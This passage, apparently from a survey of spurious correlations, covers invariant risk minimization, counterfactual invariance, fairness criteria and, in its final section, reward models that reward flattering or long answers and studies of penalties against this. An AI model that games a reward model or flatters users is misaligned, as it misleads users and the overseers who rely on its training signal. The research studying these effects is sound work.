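Only the first row is the same in both environments, so IRM keeps $X_1$ and drops $X_2$. This increases the error in the training environments, where the mean squared error is 10 and 20 with $X_1$ alone but less than 1 in both with $X_2$ alone. IRM predicts better only if the process behind $X_2$ changes. If someone held $X_2$ at one million, a rule based on it would predict at least 952,000 whatever $Y$ was, while the rule based on $X_1$ would be as accurate as before.

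Finding the best pair of $\Phi$ and $w$ is hard, because each candidate representation requires a further search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version called IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself and $w$ is a single number fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

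The second term is the penalty, which is positive if scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in environment $e$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. The penalty works as intended in the toy model, because the only linear predictors with zero penalty at both variances are $X_1$ and the constant zero.

### Why causes give stable predictions

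The idea of testing for stability across environments comes from invariant causal prediction, a method for finding causes that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) presented in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Suppose that the variables $X_S$ are all the direct causes of the label, so that

$$Y = g(X_S, \varepsilon)$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of those causes. An intervention on any variable other than $Y$ can change how often each value of $X_S$ occurs. It doesn't change the function $g$ or the noise, so the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ stays the same.

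The list of causes has to be complete. If $Y$ is the sum of two causes and we predict it from the first alone, the predictions will be off in any environment where the average of the second has changed. The argument also fails if an intervention acts on the label itself, a case Peters and colleagues exclude.

Their method runs the argument backwards. It takes every subset of the variables, predicts $Y$ from it, and tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in all environments. It then reports only the variables that belong to every subset that passed. One of their examples compares the activity of genes in undisturbed cells with their activity after researchers had knocked out other genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data, so the empty subset failed. Once they took the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, into account, the difference was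 no longer significant. (This is weaker than proof of stability, since a test on little data will pass almost anything.)

The converse, that a stable predictor must consist of causes, holds only if the environments differ enough. If they are identical, every subset of variables passes the stability test. Invariant causal prediction is conservative in that case. It reports only variables that belong to every passing subset, and because the empty subset passes, it reports no causes. IRM instead selects the representation with the lowest training error among those that pass, so with identical environments it reduces to ordinary training and keeps every useful cue.

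Two papers describe more precisely which variables can pass an invariance test. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that if the mechanism that produces the label is the same in every environment, the direct causes always pass, either alone or together with other variables that are not effects of the label. Ruling out incomplete sets of causes requires one further assumption, and ruling out sets that contain effects requires another. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) states the requirements as three conditions. Leaving out an invariant variable must break the invariance, adding a spurious one must introduce an association that varies, and the two mistakes must not cancel out exactly.

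The older method, from Peters and colleagues, requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment. In the toy model, the errors of the rule based on $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the older method's test would reject the correct rule. IRM relaxes this requirement by comparing only the expected label across environments. It also doesn't need a list of candidate causes, which would be hard to draw up for an image because the measured variables are pixels.

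### Which environments count

Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish the training environments from the larger set of all environments in which the model should work. The larger set covers every valid intervention, including hypothetical ones such as switching off the Sun. They state that a predictor is invariant across this larger set if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the label. With enough environments, then, the stability definition agrees with the causal definition that a feature is spurious if it is not a cause of the label.

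However, nobody has data from all of these environments. Suppose colour flips at a rate of 0.1 in both training environments. The share of red digits with label 1 is then 0.90 in each, so colour appears invariant. IRM would keep it and fail on the test, just as ordinary training does. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a version of this for a model in which the environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. If that shift is the same in every environment, the environments have zero diversity by the paper's measure, and no amount of data is enough to recover the invariant features.

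The number of environments needed depends on how they vary. Arjovsky and colleagues' proof for linear models requires more environments as the input gets more dimensions, though two were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues show that for coloured digits any two different flip rates are enough to identify which predictors are invariant at every flip rate. But they also construct a continuous family of environments in which even infinitely many training environments aren't enough, because the family changes direction outside the training range. They can rule this out by assuming that the probabilities are analytic functions of whatever varies, which roughly means that their behaviour on a small range determines their behaviour everywhere. Data from the training environments can't confirm this assumption, because it also covers environments outside training.

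The stability definition can give the opposite result when the environments differ in label noise instead of colour. If the colour flip rate is 0.2 in both environments, but step 2 flips 25% of labels in the first and only 10% in the second, the share of digits 5–9 with label 1 is 0.75 in the first and 0.90 in the second. The share of red digits with label 1 is 0.80 in both. By the stability definition, shape is then spurious and colour is not.

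Arjovsky and colleagues exclude such cases, because a valid intervention must not change the label's expected value given its causes. This rule seems reasonable, but applying it requires already knowing that shape is a cause of the label and colour is not. So even under the stability definition, deciding which environments to admit can require a causal graph.

Another way to narrow the set of environments is to admit only realistic changes. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, call a correlation spurious if it fails under "natural" distribution shifts, meaning those found in passively collected data. Stop signs with chipped edges count as natural but green ones don't, so red would be a good cue for stop signs. It would be spurious if the environments included repainted signs.

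### Colour as an effect, and colour as the better cue

In Colored MNIST, the final label determines the colour, so colour is an effect of the label. Painting a green digit red doesn't change its label, so colour is spurious if "spurious" means "not a cause of the label", but not if it means "having no causal link to the label". Whether a model would give the same answer for the repainted digit is a separate property, called counterfactual invariance.

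Whether a model should use colour also depends on the target. If colour flips at rate $p$ in the target, a model that always answers 1 for red and 0 for green is right with probability $1-p$, while a perfect digit reader is right 75% of the time.

| Colour flip rate in the target | Colour alone | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 75% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
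| 0.90 | 10% | 75% |

Colour predicts the label more accurately than shape whenever $p$ is below 0.25. In that range, adding shape to colour doesn't make the binary predictions more accurate, because colour is more likely to be right when the two disagree. For a target that resembles the pooled training data, where $p$ averages 0.15, the best invariant model loses ten percentage points of accuracy by guarding against a change that doesn't occur.

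This arithmetic also shows a problem with the target-relative definition, which calls a cue spurious if it adds no information in the target. Colour meets that definition at a flip rate of 0.50. At 0.90, colour is very informative, but its relationship to the label is the reverse of the one in training. Taken literally, the definition therefore doesn't count colour as spurious relative to the test environment where using it causes the most errors. One repair is to call a cue spurious if the rule a model learns from it in training raises the model's error in the target.

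### Failures of the training method and of the definition

A model trained with IRM can do badly even if the environments are suitable. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, the group of the digit and its colour. The group does not match the label at rate $\alpha$, and the colour does not match it at rate $\beta$. A predictor outputs a number whose sign is the predicted label and whose size is the confidence. Its loss is half the average squared distance between this number and the true label, which is $+1$ or $-1$.

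In their counterexample, $\alpha$ is always 0.1, while $\beta$ is 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 in the test, so shape is the better cue. They compared ordinary training, IRM by its full definition, and IRM with the classifier restricted to a single multiplier, which is the condition the practical penalty enforces. The two output columns are for digits 5–9.

| Method | Output, colour agrees with shape | Output, colour disagrees | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 0.25 | Test loss |
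|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full definition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, single multiplier | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The full definition ignores colour, as intended. The restricted version depends on colour more than ordinary training does and has the highest test loss of the three. It gets through because the penalty checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by one number would help:

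$$\mathbb{E}[(\Phi(X)-Y)\,\Phi(X)] = 0$$

For any given predictor, the left-hand side is linear in $\beta$. A predictor that passes at two flip rates therefore passes at all of them, so extra environments can't rule it out.

The training method fails here, but the definition correctly rejects the colour-dependent predictor. The failure is also milder than one would guess from the losses. It misplaces confidence without lowering accuracy, because the sign always follows the shape and all three predictors therefore give the same yes-or-no answers. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these flip rates, the practical method did about as well as ordinary training rather than worse. On the original Colored MNIST it did much better, although choosing its settings from the training environments alone would have picked a network with a higher test loss than always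 answering zero.

The second example is a problem for the full definition. There are two cues, each with the values $-1$, 0 and 1. Given either cue alone, the expected label is 0.3 times the cue's value in every environment. The environments differ in how often the second cue is 0 and therefore uninformative. The first cue always gives a loss of 0.47. The second gives $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ ranges from $-1/6$ to $1/3$ and is larger where the cue is more often 0. The combination of the two cues is not stable, so IRM can use only one. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM uses the second cue, which has the higher loss wherever $\theta$ is positive.

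The loss differs by at most 0.03 in this example, but the reason it differs applies more generally. Invariance constrains the label given the features, but not how often the informative feature values occur. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) splits the error in a target into the error in the source, a part due to changes in the label given the features, and a part due to changes in the features themselves. IRM addresses the second part but not the third. So although the definition correctly classifies neither cue as spurious, the invariant predictor that does best in training may not do best elsewhere.

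Sampling error can also make the definition fail on real samples. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the single-multiplier version finds the right predictor, and imitated sampling error by slightly changing the flip rates, for instance from 0.25 and 0.1 to 0.245 and 0.105. That version then found only the constant zero predictor. In practice, users have to tolerate small differences between environments, and the definition doesn't specify how large those differences can be.

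### Colour tied to the label by selection

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether IRM's advantage depends on how the colour comes to match the label, using three new versions of Colored MNIST. In the first, they left out the label noise, gave every digit a random colour, and then kept each picture with probability $1-\psi$ if its colour matched the label and $\psi$ if it didn't. They set $\psi$ to 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 in the test. In the second version, the colour depends on whether the label flipped in step 2, so the flip is a common cause of the label and the colour. The third mixes this rule with the original one. The table shows test error with 60,000 training examples.

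| What determines the colour | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, without label noise | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| The label (original version) | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Whether the label flipped | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| A mixture of the last two | 59.7% | 32.8% |

In the selection version the share of red digits with label 1 is 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, much as in the original, yet ordinary training does very well. The shape of a digit now determines its label, so the label given the whole image is the same in every environment, and colour adds nothing to it. If we apply the stability definition to colour by itself, colour is spurious. If we apply it to the whole image, nothing is wrong, and IRM has no reason to remove anything. (One could also compare the share of red digits among those with a given label, and that varies here too.)

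Colour can still cause errors in a network trained on too few digits to learn their shapes well. With 1,000 examples, the test error was 47% for ordinary training and 43% for IRM, and both fell steadily as the number of examples increased.

Selection is harmless in this result because the labels have no noise. With noisy labels, it can cause the same trouble as a causal link between label and colour. Suppose we flip 25% of the labels first, then colour the digits at random and select them by whether the colour matches the flipped label. The selected collection then has exactly the same distribution as the original Colored MNIST with $p = \psi$. The label causes the colour in the original, but there is no causal link between them in the selected collection, so colour is spurious only in the selected collection under the "no causal link" reading. Under the stability definition, colour must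 have the same status in both, because that definition depends only on the distributions.

The version in which colour depends on the flip has the opposite problem. If both groups of digits are equally common, colour alone carries no information about the label in any environment. It helps only in combination with shape, by indicating whether to trust the shape. Testing one cue at a time would therefore find no instability, yet a model trained in the ordinary way got two thirds of the test answers wrong. IRM tests whole representations and does detect the instability, but its 45% error is only slightly better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations of this kind are harder to remove and that removing them may require more data. Even on the original version, IRM's test error was 77% with 1,000 examples and 60% with 10,000.

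These results bear on how often the method is likely to help. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which one character argues that most image labels come from people looking at the image. If annotators everywhere agree, this character says, the way labels depend on pixels is stable and ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding. The other character replies that some labels don't come from the input, as when a model predicts the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray.

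### Choosing the environments

Unlike most datasets, Colored MNIST has its environments marked. Splitting a dataset at random doesn't help, because both halves have the same distribution and every cue appears stable. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create variation but may also destroy the invariance that the method relies on.

In the coloured digits, either colour or shape can be spurious, depending on how we split the pictures into environments. If we pool the two training environments, colour disagrees with the label in 15% of pictures. We can then put the pictures whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Red pictures always have label 1 in the first and never in the second, while digits 5–9 have label 1 in 75% of cases in both, so colour is spurious. But nothing in the pictures favours this split over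 one based on whether shape agrees with the label. With that split, digits 5–9 always have label 1 in one environment and never in the other, while red pictures have label 1 in 85% of cases in both, so shape is spurious.

Recent methods for finding environments automatically need some assumption to determine which cues are spurious. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) assumes that some representation has an invariant relation to the label, and uses this to argue for diverse environments. Its formal guarantees don't depend on that assumption, so they can hold even if the spurious cues haven't been identified.

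*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) models trajectories of physical and other systems when neither the environment of each trajectory nor the number of environments is known. It chooses the environment assignments and the model together to minimise prediction error. For coloured digits, low error would not be enough to choose a split, because if each environment could have its own classifier, sorting by colour and sorting by shape would both allow perfect prediction.

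*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checking environments that researchers have constructed by measuring how much each input feature reveals about which environment an example came from. If no single feature reveals at least 0.05 nats (a unit of information), the paper treats the environments as too similar for its invariance penalty to be useful. The check may suit that penalty, but it would be a poor test for IRM. In Colored MNIST, half of the digits are red in every environment and the mix of shapes never changes, so neither colour nor shape on its own reveals anything about the environment. The check would therefore reject the two training environments, even though IRM uses the difference between them to detect that colour is unstable.

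## Product reviews and changes that should not alter a prediction

Anyone who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test this without sorting the data into environments, by changing the cue in one example, leaving the rest of that example alone and seeing whether the prediction changes. Researchers call this a stress test. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes its prediction, even though a warning can help a shopper as much as a recommendation.

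To define what passing such a test means, let $Z$ be the property that should not matter, here the sentiment of the review. Let $X(z)$ be the text we would have seen if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had been the same. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if, except in cases of probability zero,

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

The analyst chooses $Z$. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and the formula can't show whether the analyst is right. If an analyst chose sentiment as $Z$ when predicting reviewers' star ratings, an invariant predictor would be nearly useless.

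The label doesn't appear in the formula either. We intervene on the cue, as in the causal definition, but look for a change in the prediction instead of the label. Counterfactual invariance is therefore a property of a model, and we can require it for any cue, including one that does affect the label.

A counterfactual review also differs from an edited one. A customer who had liked the shoes might have written a longer, more detailed review, and $X(z)$ includes those changes, while replacing one adjective does not make them. A model that based its predictions on review length could therefore give the same prediction after the adjective was replaced without being counterfactually invariant to sentiment.

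### How sentiment and helpfulness become linked

Veitch and colleagues split the text $X$ into three parts by how each relates to $Z$ and to the label $Y$. This avoids the hopeless task of listing everything in a text that might affect its helpfulness, such as topic, tone and writing quality.

| Part of the text | Relation to *Z* and *Y* | Possible example in a shoe review |
|---|---|---|
| $X_Z^\perp$ | *Z* does not affect it, but it may affect *Y* | the topic |
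| $X_Y^\perp$ | It does not affect *Y*, but *Z* may affect it | "great" or "bad", if readers ignore tone |
| $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ | *Z* affects it and it affects *Y* | the amount of detail, if enthusiastic reviewers write more |

An invariant predictor can depend only on $X_Z^\perp$, which is the core feature under this definition. Veitch and colleagues prove that this part exists if $Z$ is discrete, and nobody has to know which words belong to it.

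In the review example, the text causes the label, because shoppers read the review before they vote. Sentiment can affect helpfulness through the amount of detail. A common cause, such as the type of product, can also make sentiment and helpfulness associated even if neither affects the other. This happens if books get more positive reviews than clothes and people who buy books click "helpful" more often.

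Their anti-causal example is a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text. Here $Z$ is the genre, and the model fails the stress test because replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the predicted rating. Genre and rating may be confounded if fans of romantic comedies give all films higher ratings than horror fans do. Selection may also link them. If the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, the horror films in it will have higher ratings than horror films in general.

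Veitch and colleagues call an association *purely spurious* if

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^\perp, Z$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Once we know $Z$ and the part of the text that $Z$ doesn't affect, the rest of the text contains no further information about the label. If enthusiastic reviewers write more useful detail, the association between sentiment and helpfulness is not purely spurious. By the causal definition, sentiment is then not spurious at all, because changing it changes how helpful the review is. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide whether a model may use such a link.

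### A different independence for each causal structure

We never observe both versions of the same review, so we can't check the definition directly on an ordinary dataset, but we can check some of its consequences. An invariant predictor depends only on $X_Z^\perp$, so any independence between $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ must also hold between the prediction and $Z$. The causal graph determines which independence holds.

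Suppose first that the text causes the label and that a hidden common cause links $Z$ to $Y$. Then $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ are connected only through the label, which both of them (or their causes) affect. Two causes of the same effect stay independent as long as we don't condition on the effect, so

$$f(X) \perp Z$$

Conditioning on the label would break this independence. Among reviews with many helpful votes, one with little useful content probably got its votes for another reason, such as being about a book, and book reviews tend to be positive.

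In the anti-causal graph, the label affects $X_Z^\perp$ and is also associated with $Z$. If comedies have higher ratings, their reviews will contain more praise, so $X_Z^\perp$ will differ between genres. Among films with the same rating, this difference disappears:

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

The same conditional independence holds when the text causes the label but selection links $Z$ to $Y$, if there is no confounding and the association is purely spurious. Restricting the data to selected reviews links $X_Z^\perp$ to $Z$, and holding the label fixed removes that link.

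The choice of test matters for the coloured digits. In the first training environment, 65% of red digits are 5–9, compared with 35% of green ones, so the output of a perfect digit reader is not independent of colour. But among pictures with label 1, 75% of the digits are 5–9 in both colours, so the digit reader passes the conditional test. That test needs only one environment, whereas invariant risk minimization needs two, but someone has to identify colour as possibly spurious and record it for every picture.

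Veitch and colleagues turn each independence into a training penalty. They measure how far apart two distributions are by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when the distributions are identical. If $Z$ and $Y$ are both binary, the penalties are

$$\text{marginal} = \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\, P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{y=0}^{1} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\, P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big)$$

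They add one of these, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual training error.

### Amazon reviews with planted and natural cues

To test the penalties where exact counterfactuals are available, Veitch and colleagues planted a cue in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The language model BERT had to predict from the first twenty tokens (words or parts of words) whether a review gave four or five stars. They set $Z$ for each review by a coin toss and marked common words to match, for example changing "the" to "thexxxxx" when $Z$ was 1. Swapping the suffixes gives exactly the text that the opposite result would have produced. They then selected reviews so that $Y$ equalled $Z$ in only 30% of them, which left 13,315 for training.

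This task is anti-causal, because reviewers write the text to explain their score, so the conditional penalty is the one that matches it. With that penalty, swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced accuracy on data like the training data. This is expected, because a perfect classifier would predict 1 for 30% of reviews with $Z=1$ and 70% of those with $Z=0$, and the marginal penalty, unlike the conditional one, penalizes that difference.

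For a more natural cue, they used a high or low star rating as a proxy for sentiment and set two tasks. One was to predict whether a review would get many helpful votes, which is causal. The other was to predict whether the product had the tag "Clothing", which is anti-causal because the product affects what people write about it. In both tasks, the label equalled $Z$ in 30% of the training examples, and this share varied across the test sets, up to 80%. A rule that used only sentiment, by predicting the opposite of $Z$, would be right for 70% of the training examples but only 20% of the examples in the 80% test set.

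Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply in both tasks as the association reversed. In the helpfulness task, the model did worse than chance when the association reached 0.8. The penalty that matched the causal structure gave the best accuracy on the hardest test sets, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training data. It also made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to these swaps.

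The helpfulness data don't quite have the causal structure that Veitch and colleagues intended. The researchers created the association by varying the threshold for "many votes" with the star rating. The rating therefore directly helps determine the label, and intervening on the rating would change the label. By the causal definition, sentiment is not spurious in this dataset. As with the selected coloured digits, however, a different causal structure (here a hidden common cause) could have produced exactly the same distribution and therefore the same training results.

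### Negation in pairs of sentences

Veitch and colleagues also used MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which negations such as "never" and "not" are associated with the label "contradiction". The annotators received the label first and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the task is anti-causal and the conditional penalty should work better.

They set $Z$ to 1 if the second sentence contained a word from a short list of negations, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and $Z$ where the model did worst. The conditional penalty improved worst-group accuracy substantially and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty brought no improvement over ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same answer, which is perfectly invariant but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

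This experiment supports the claim about accuracy better than the claim about invariance. Deleting "not" from a sentence often changes the correct label, so that edit would be a poor stress test. Veitch and colleagues treat the word as a proxy for whether the writer intended to use a negation. The counterfactual is then a different sentence that the writer would have composed for the same label, and nobody has collected those sentences.

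### When an invariant predictor is not the best one

Veitch and colleagues consider targets in which the causal relationships and the share of each label are the same as in training, but the non-causal association between $Y$ and $Z$ may differ. They prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest error in training also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor in every such target.

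For the anti-causal graph, the argument follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(Y=y \mid X_Z^\perp) = \frac{P(X_Z^\perp \mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y)}{\sum_{y'} P(X_Z^\perp \mid Y=y')\,P(Y=y')}$$

Everything on the right stays the same in the new target, so the best prediction from $X_Z^\perp$ also stays the same. When the text causes the label and a hidden variable confounds their relationship, the proof also requires the association to be purely spurious and the effects to be additive. Suppose that book buyers value long reviews and shoe buyers value short ones. A change in the mix of products would then change the best prediction for a long review, even if the predictor ignored sentiment.

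The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other. A predictor that is not invariant may do better in every target, because an invariant predictor cannot use any information that passes from $Z$ through the text, even information that is always useful. Veitch and colleagues prove this with an example in which the input is 1 only if $Y$ and $Z$ are both 1. Suppose, for instance, that reviewers write "hilarious" in every review of a good comedy and in no other review. The model's only input is whether the word appears, and it has to predict whether the film is good.

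A predictor that is invariant to genre must ignore the word "hilarious", because the review of a good drama would have contained it if the film had been a comedy. The predictor therefore always gives the same answer, and is right half the time if half the films are good. But "hilarious" appears only in reviews of good films, so a model that answers "good" if it sees the word and "bad" otherwise is right about every bad film and every good comedy. Its accuracy is 65% if 30% of good films are comedies, and 90% if 80% are. It never does worse than the invariant predictor, however common comedies are among good films.

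This can't happen under the theorem's conditions if the association is purely spurious and each value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label. Any predictor that does better in one target by using $Z$ will then do worse in another where the association is reversed, so the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error. The guarantee is therefore strongest for cues like the planted suffixes and weakest for sentiment or length, which may affect how good a text is.

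### Independence without invariance

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that passing the right independence test is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, since a predictor that passes may still change its answers when $Z$ changes. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that passing proves little about individual examples.

They give an example with two coin tosses, $Z$ and $U$, in which the output is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. The output is 1 half the time whatever $Z$ is, so it is independent of $Z$. But turning over the coin for $Z$ always changes the output.

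More generally, take a model in which $Z$ alone affects a binary output $\hat Y$, apart from noise, and suppose that the output is 0 with probability $p$ for both values of $Z$. The formulas of Fawkes and Evans then allow the share of cases in which changing $Z$ leaves the output the same to be anything in the range

$$|1-2p| \;\le\; P(\hat Y(0)=\hat Y(1)) \;\le\; 1$$

For $p=0.5$, that share can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. For $p=0.9$, it is between 80% and 100%, but only because the output is nearly always 0. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence tests alone imply no bound.

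They also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictors are those whose inputs $Z$ does not affect. If $Z$ affects every input, only a constant predictor is invariant. Roughly, this is because in a typical model every text has some probability of turning into any other text when $Z$ changes, so an invariant predictor must give all texts the same answer.

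However, "almost all" here refers to models whose probabilities are chosen as if at random, and real processes can be far more orderly. For example, changing the suffix on "the" never changes any other word, so a model that ignores the suffixes is invariant without being constant. Fawkes and Evans give a similar exception, in which $Z$ adds 2 to a number and the outcome depends only on whether the number is even. The result is more worrying for sentiment, because sentiment may affect any word in a review.

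One reply is that stable accuracy doesn't require invariance for each example. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data whose sources are linked to the labels, uses the theorem of Veitch and colleagues with the source as $Z$. If $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, the error rate for each label is the same in every source. Accuracy therefore stays the same when the link between source and label changes, provided the overall mix of labels doesn't change. The coin-toss objection doesn't affect this argument, which relies only on the independence. A user who cares about individual decisions would need more than that independence.

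Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, look for an independence that does guarantee invariance. They use a weaker definition, in which the distribution of predictions has to stay the same among cases with the same observed variables $W$. They also assume that we know the causal graph, and that the observed values determine the hidden noise behind them. If $S$ is a set of variables that accounts for the confounding, the condition is

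$$f(X) \perp (Z, W) \mid S$$

If the inputs are all among $Z$, $W$ and $S$, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the prediction can be independent of $W$ given $S$ only if it is a function of $S$ alone. Meeting this condition exactly therefore leads back to the simplest method, which is to use only inputs that $Z$ doesn't affect.

In practice, Quinzan and colleagues meet the condition only approximately. They add a penalty for dependence, and report that eliminating the dependence usually reduces accuracy too much to be useful. They advise training a model without the penalty, deciding how much accuracy to give up, for instance 5%, and then using the strongest penalty within that limit. In simulated data, where they could compute the counterfactuals, lower measured dependence was associated with predictions that varied less when they changed $Z$. In the two settings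 that Veitch and colleagues studied, the method performed about as well as theirs.

But Quinzan and colleagues write that they found it hard to give convincing real examples in which their assumptions hold. Their results are good evidence that the penalty can reduce sensitivity to $Z$, but one still needs to know the graph.

Another option is to produce the counterfactuals. *RATE* (2024) measures how much an attribute of a text affects a model's score by rewriting the text to change that attribute. It finds that comparing texts with and without the attribute can give badly biased estimates. However, no objective standard exists for a good rewrite, so someone has to judge whether anything else changed. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) similarly measures counterfactual invariance in trained models instead of enforcing it during training.

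### The connection to fairness

If $Z$ is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. The two independence conditions are also fairness criteria. *Demographic parity* requires $f(X) \perp Z$, so each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. *Equalized odds* requires $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, so people with the same true label receive favourable decisions at the same rate in every group.

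Researchers disagree about how closely counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are related. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) describes its criterion as a counterfactual analogue of demographic parity and gives conditions under which it implies demographic parity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. A later paper disputes the equivalence in its title, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

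The coin-toss example shows that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. An employer could hire half of each group but would have made the opposite decision about every applicant if they had belonged to the other group. Counterfactual fairness does not always imply demographic parity either. In the anti-causal graph, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies equalized odds, but if the true labels are more often favourable in one group, its predictions can be too, which violates demographic parity.

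Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the group fairness criterion that matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the data are biased. The criterion is demographic parity for measurement error, equalized odds for selection on the label, and calibration for selection on the predictors. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same frequency of the true label in every group. They also show that, under plausible conditions, the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one in a target distribution without the bias, so fairness lowers accuracy only when we measure accuracy on the biased data.

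### Flattery and length in reward models

Researchers have since applied the same penalties to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. If people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model may score answers highly for being long or flattering, and the language model will learn to produce more answers like that.

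In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted such a cue. In their prompts, a user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and adds that they are not sure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the preferred answer with probability 80% and the rejected one with 20%. They trained reward models on these pairs with and without a penalty, and used each to train a version of the language model Llama-3 8B. From each version, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. The table shows how often all 50 contained the phrase, averaged over three training runs.

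| Penalty on the reward model | Prompts where all 50 answers had the phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 92.67% |
| Marginal | 62.64% |
| Conditional, separately for preferred and rejected answers | 19.78% |

Wang and colleagues derive the marginal condition from their causal graph, yet the conditional penalty worked far better. This is probably because they added the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the label determines the cue, as in the coloured digits. Of the answers with the phrase, 80% are preferred. Even a reward model that measured quality perfectly would therefore score answers with the phrase higher on average, and the marginal penalty would penalize this difference.

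The large drop shows that the penalty can suppress a planted phrase. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, because in these prompts the user is right and the phrase is true. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests sycophancy more directly, using responses that are flattering but wrong, and reports that a standard reward model was vulnerable to the bias.

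Wang and colleagues also tested a cue like the one in the shoe reviews. In their version of each review dataset, every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food in Yelp restaurant reviews. They trained the language model with each reward model, then had it classify reviews as positive or negative. Their bias score measures how far mentioning the concept shifts the answer towards positive or negative, and is ideally zero. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset, ignoring the sign of the bias.

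| Penalty | Yelp accuracy | Yelp bias | IMDB accuracy | IMDB bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 13.9 | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| Marginal | 97.7% | 3.8 | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Conditional | 98.6% | 0.6 | 57.6% | 6.2 |

The accuracies are for reviews that mention the concept. On Yelp, both penalties improved accuracy and reduced bias. On IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced bias the most, but accuracy fell to 57.6%. A model that guessed at random would also have a bias near zero, so low bias doesn't prove that the model has learned to classify reviews correctly.

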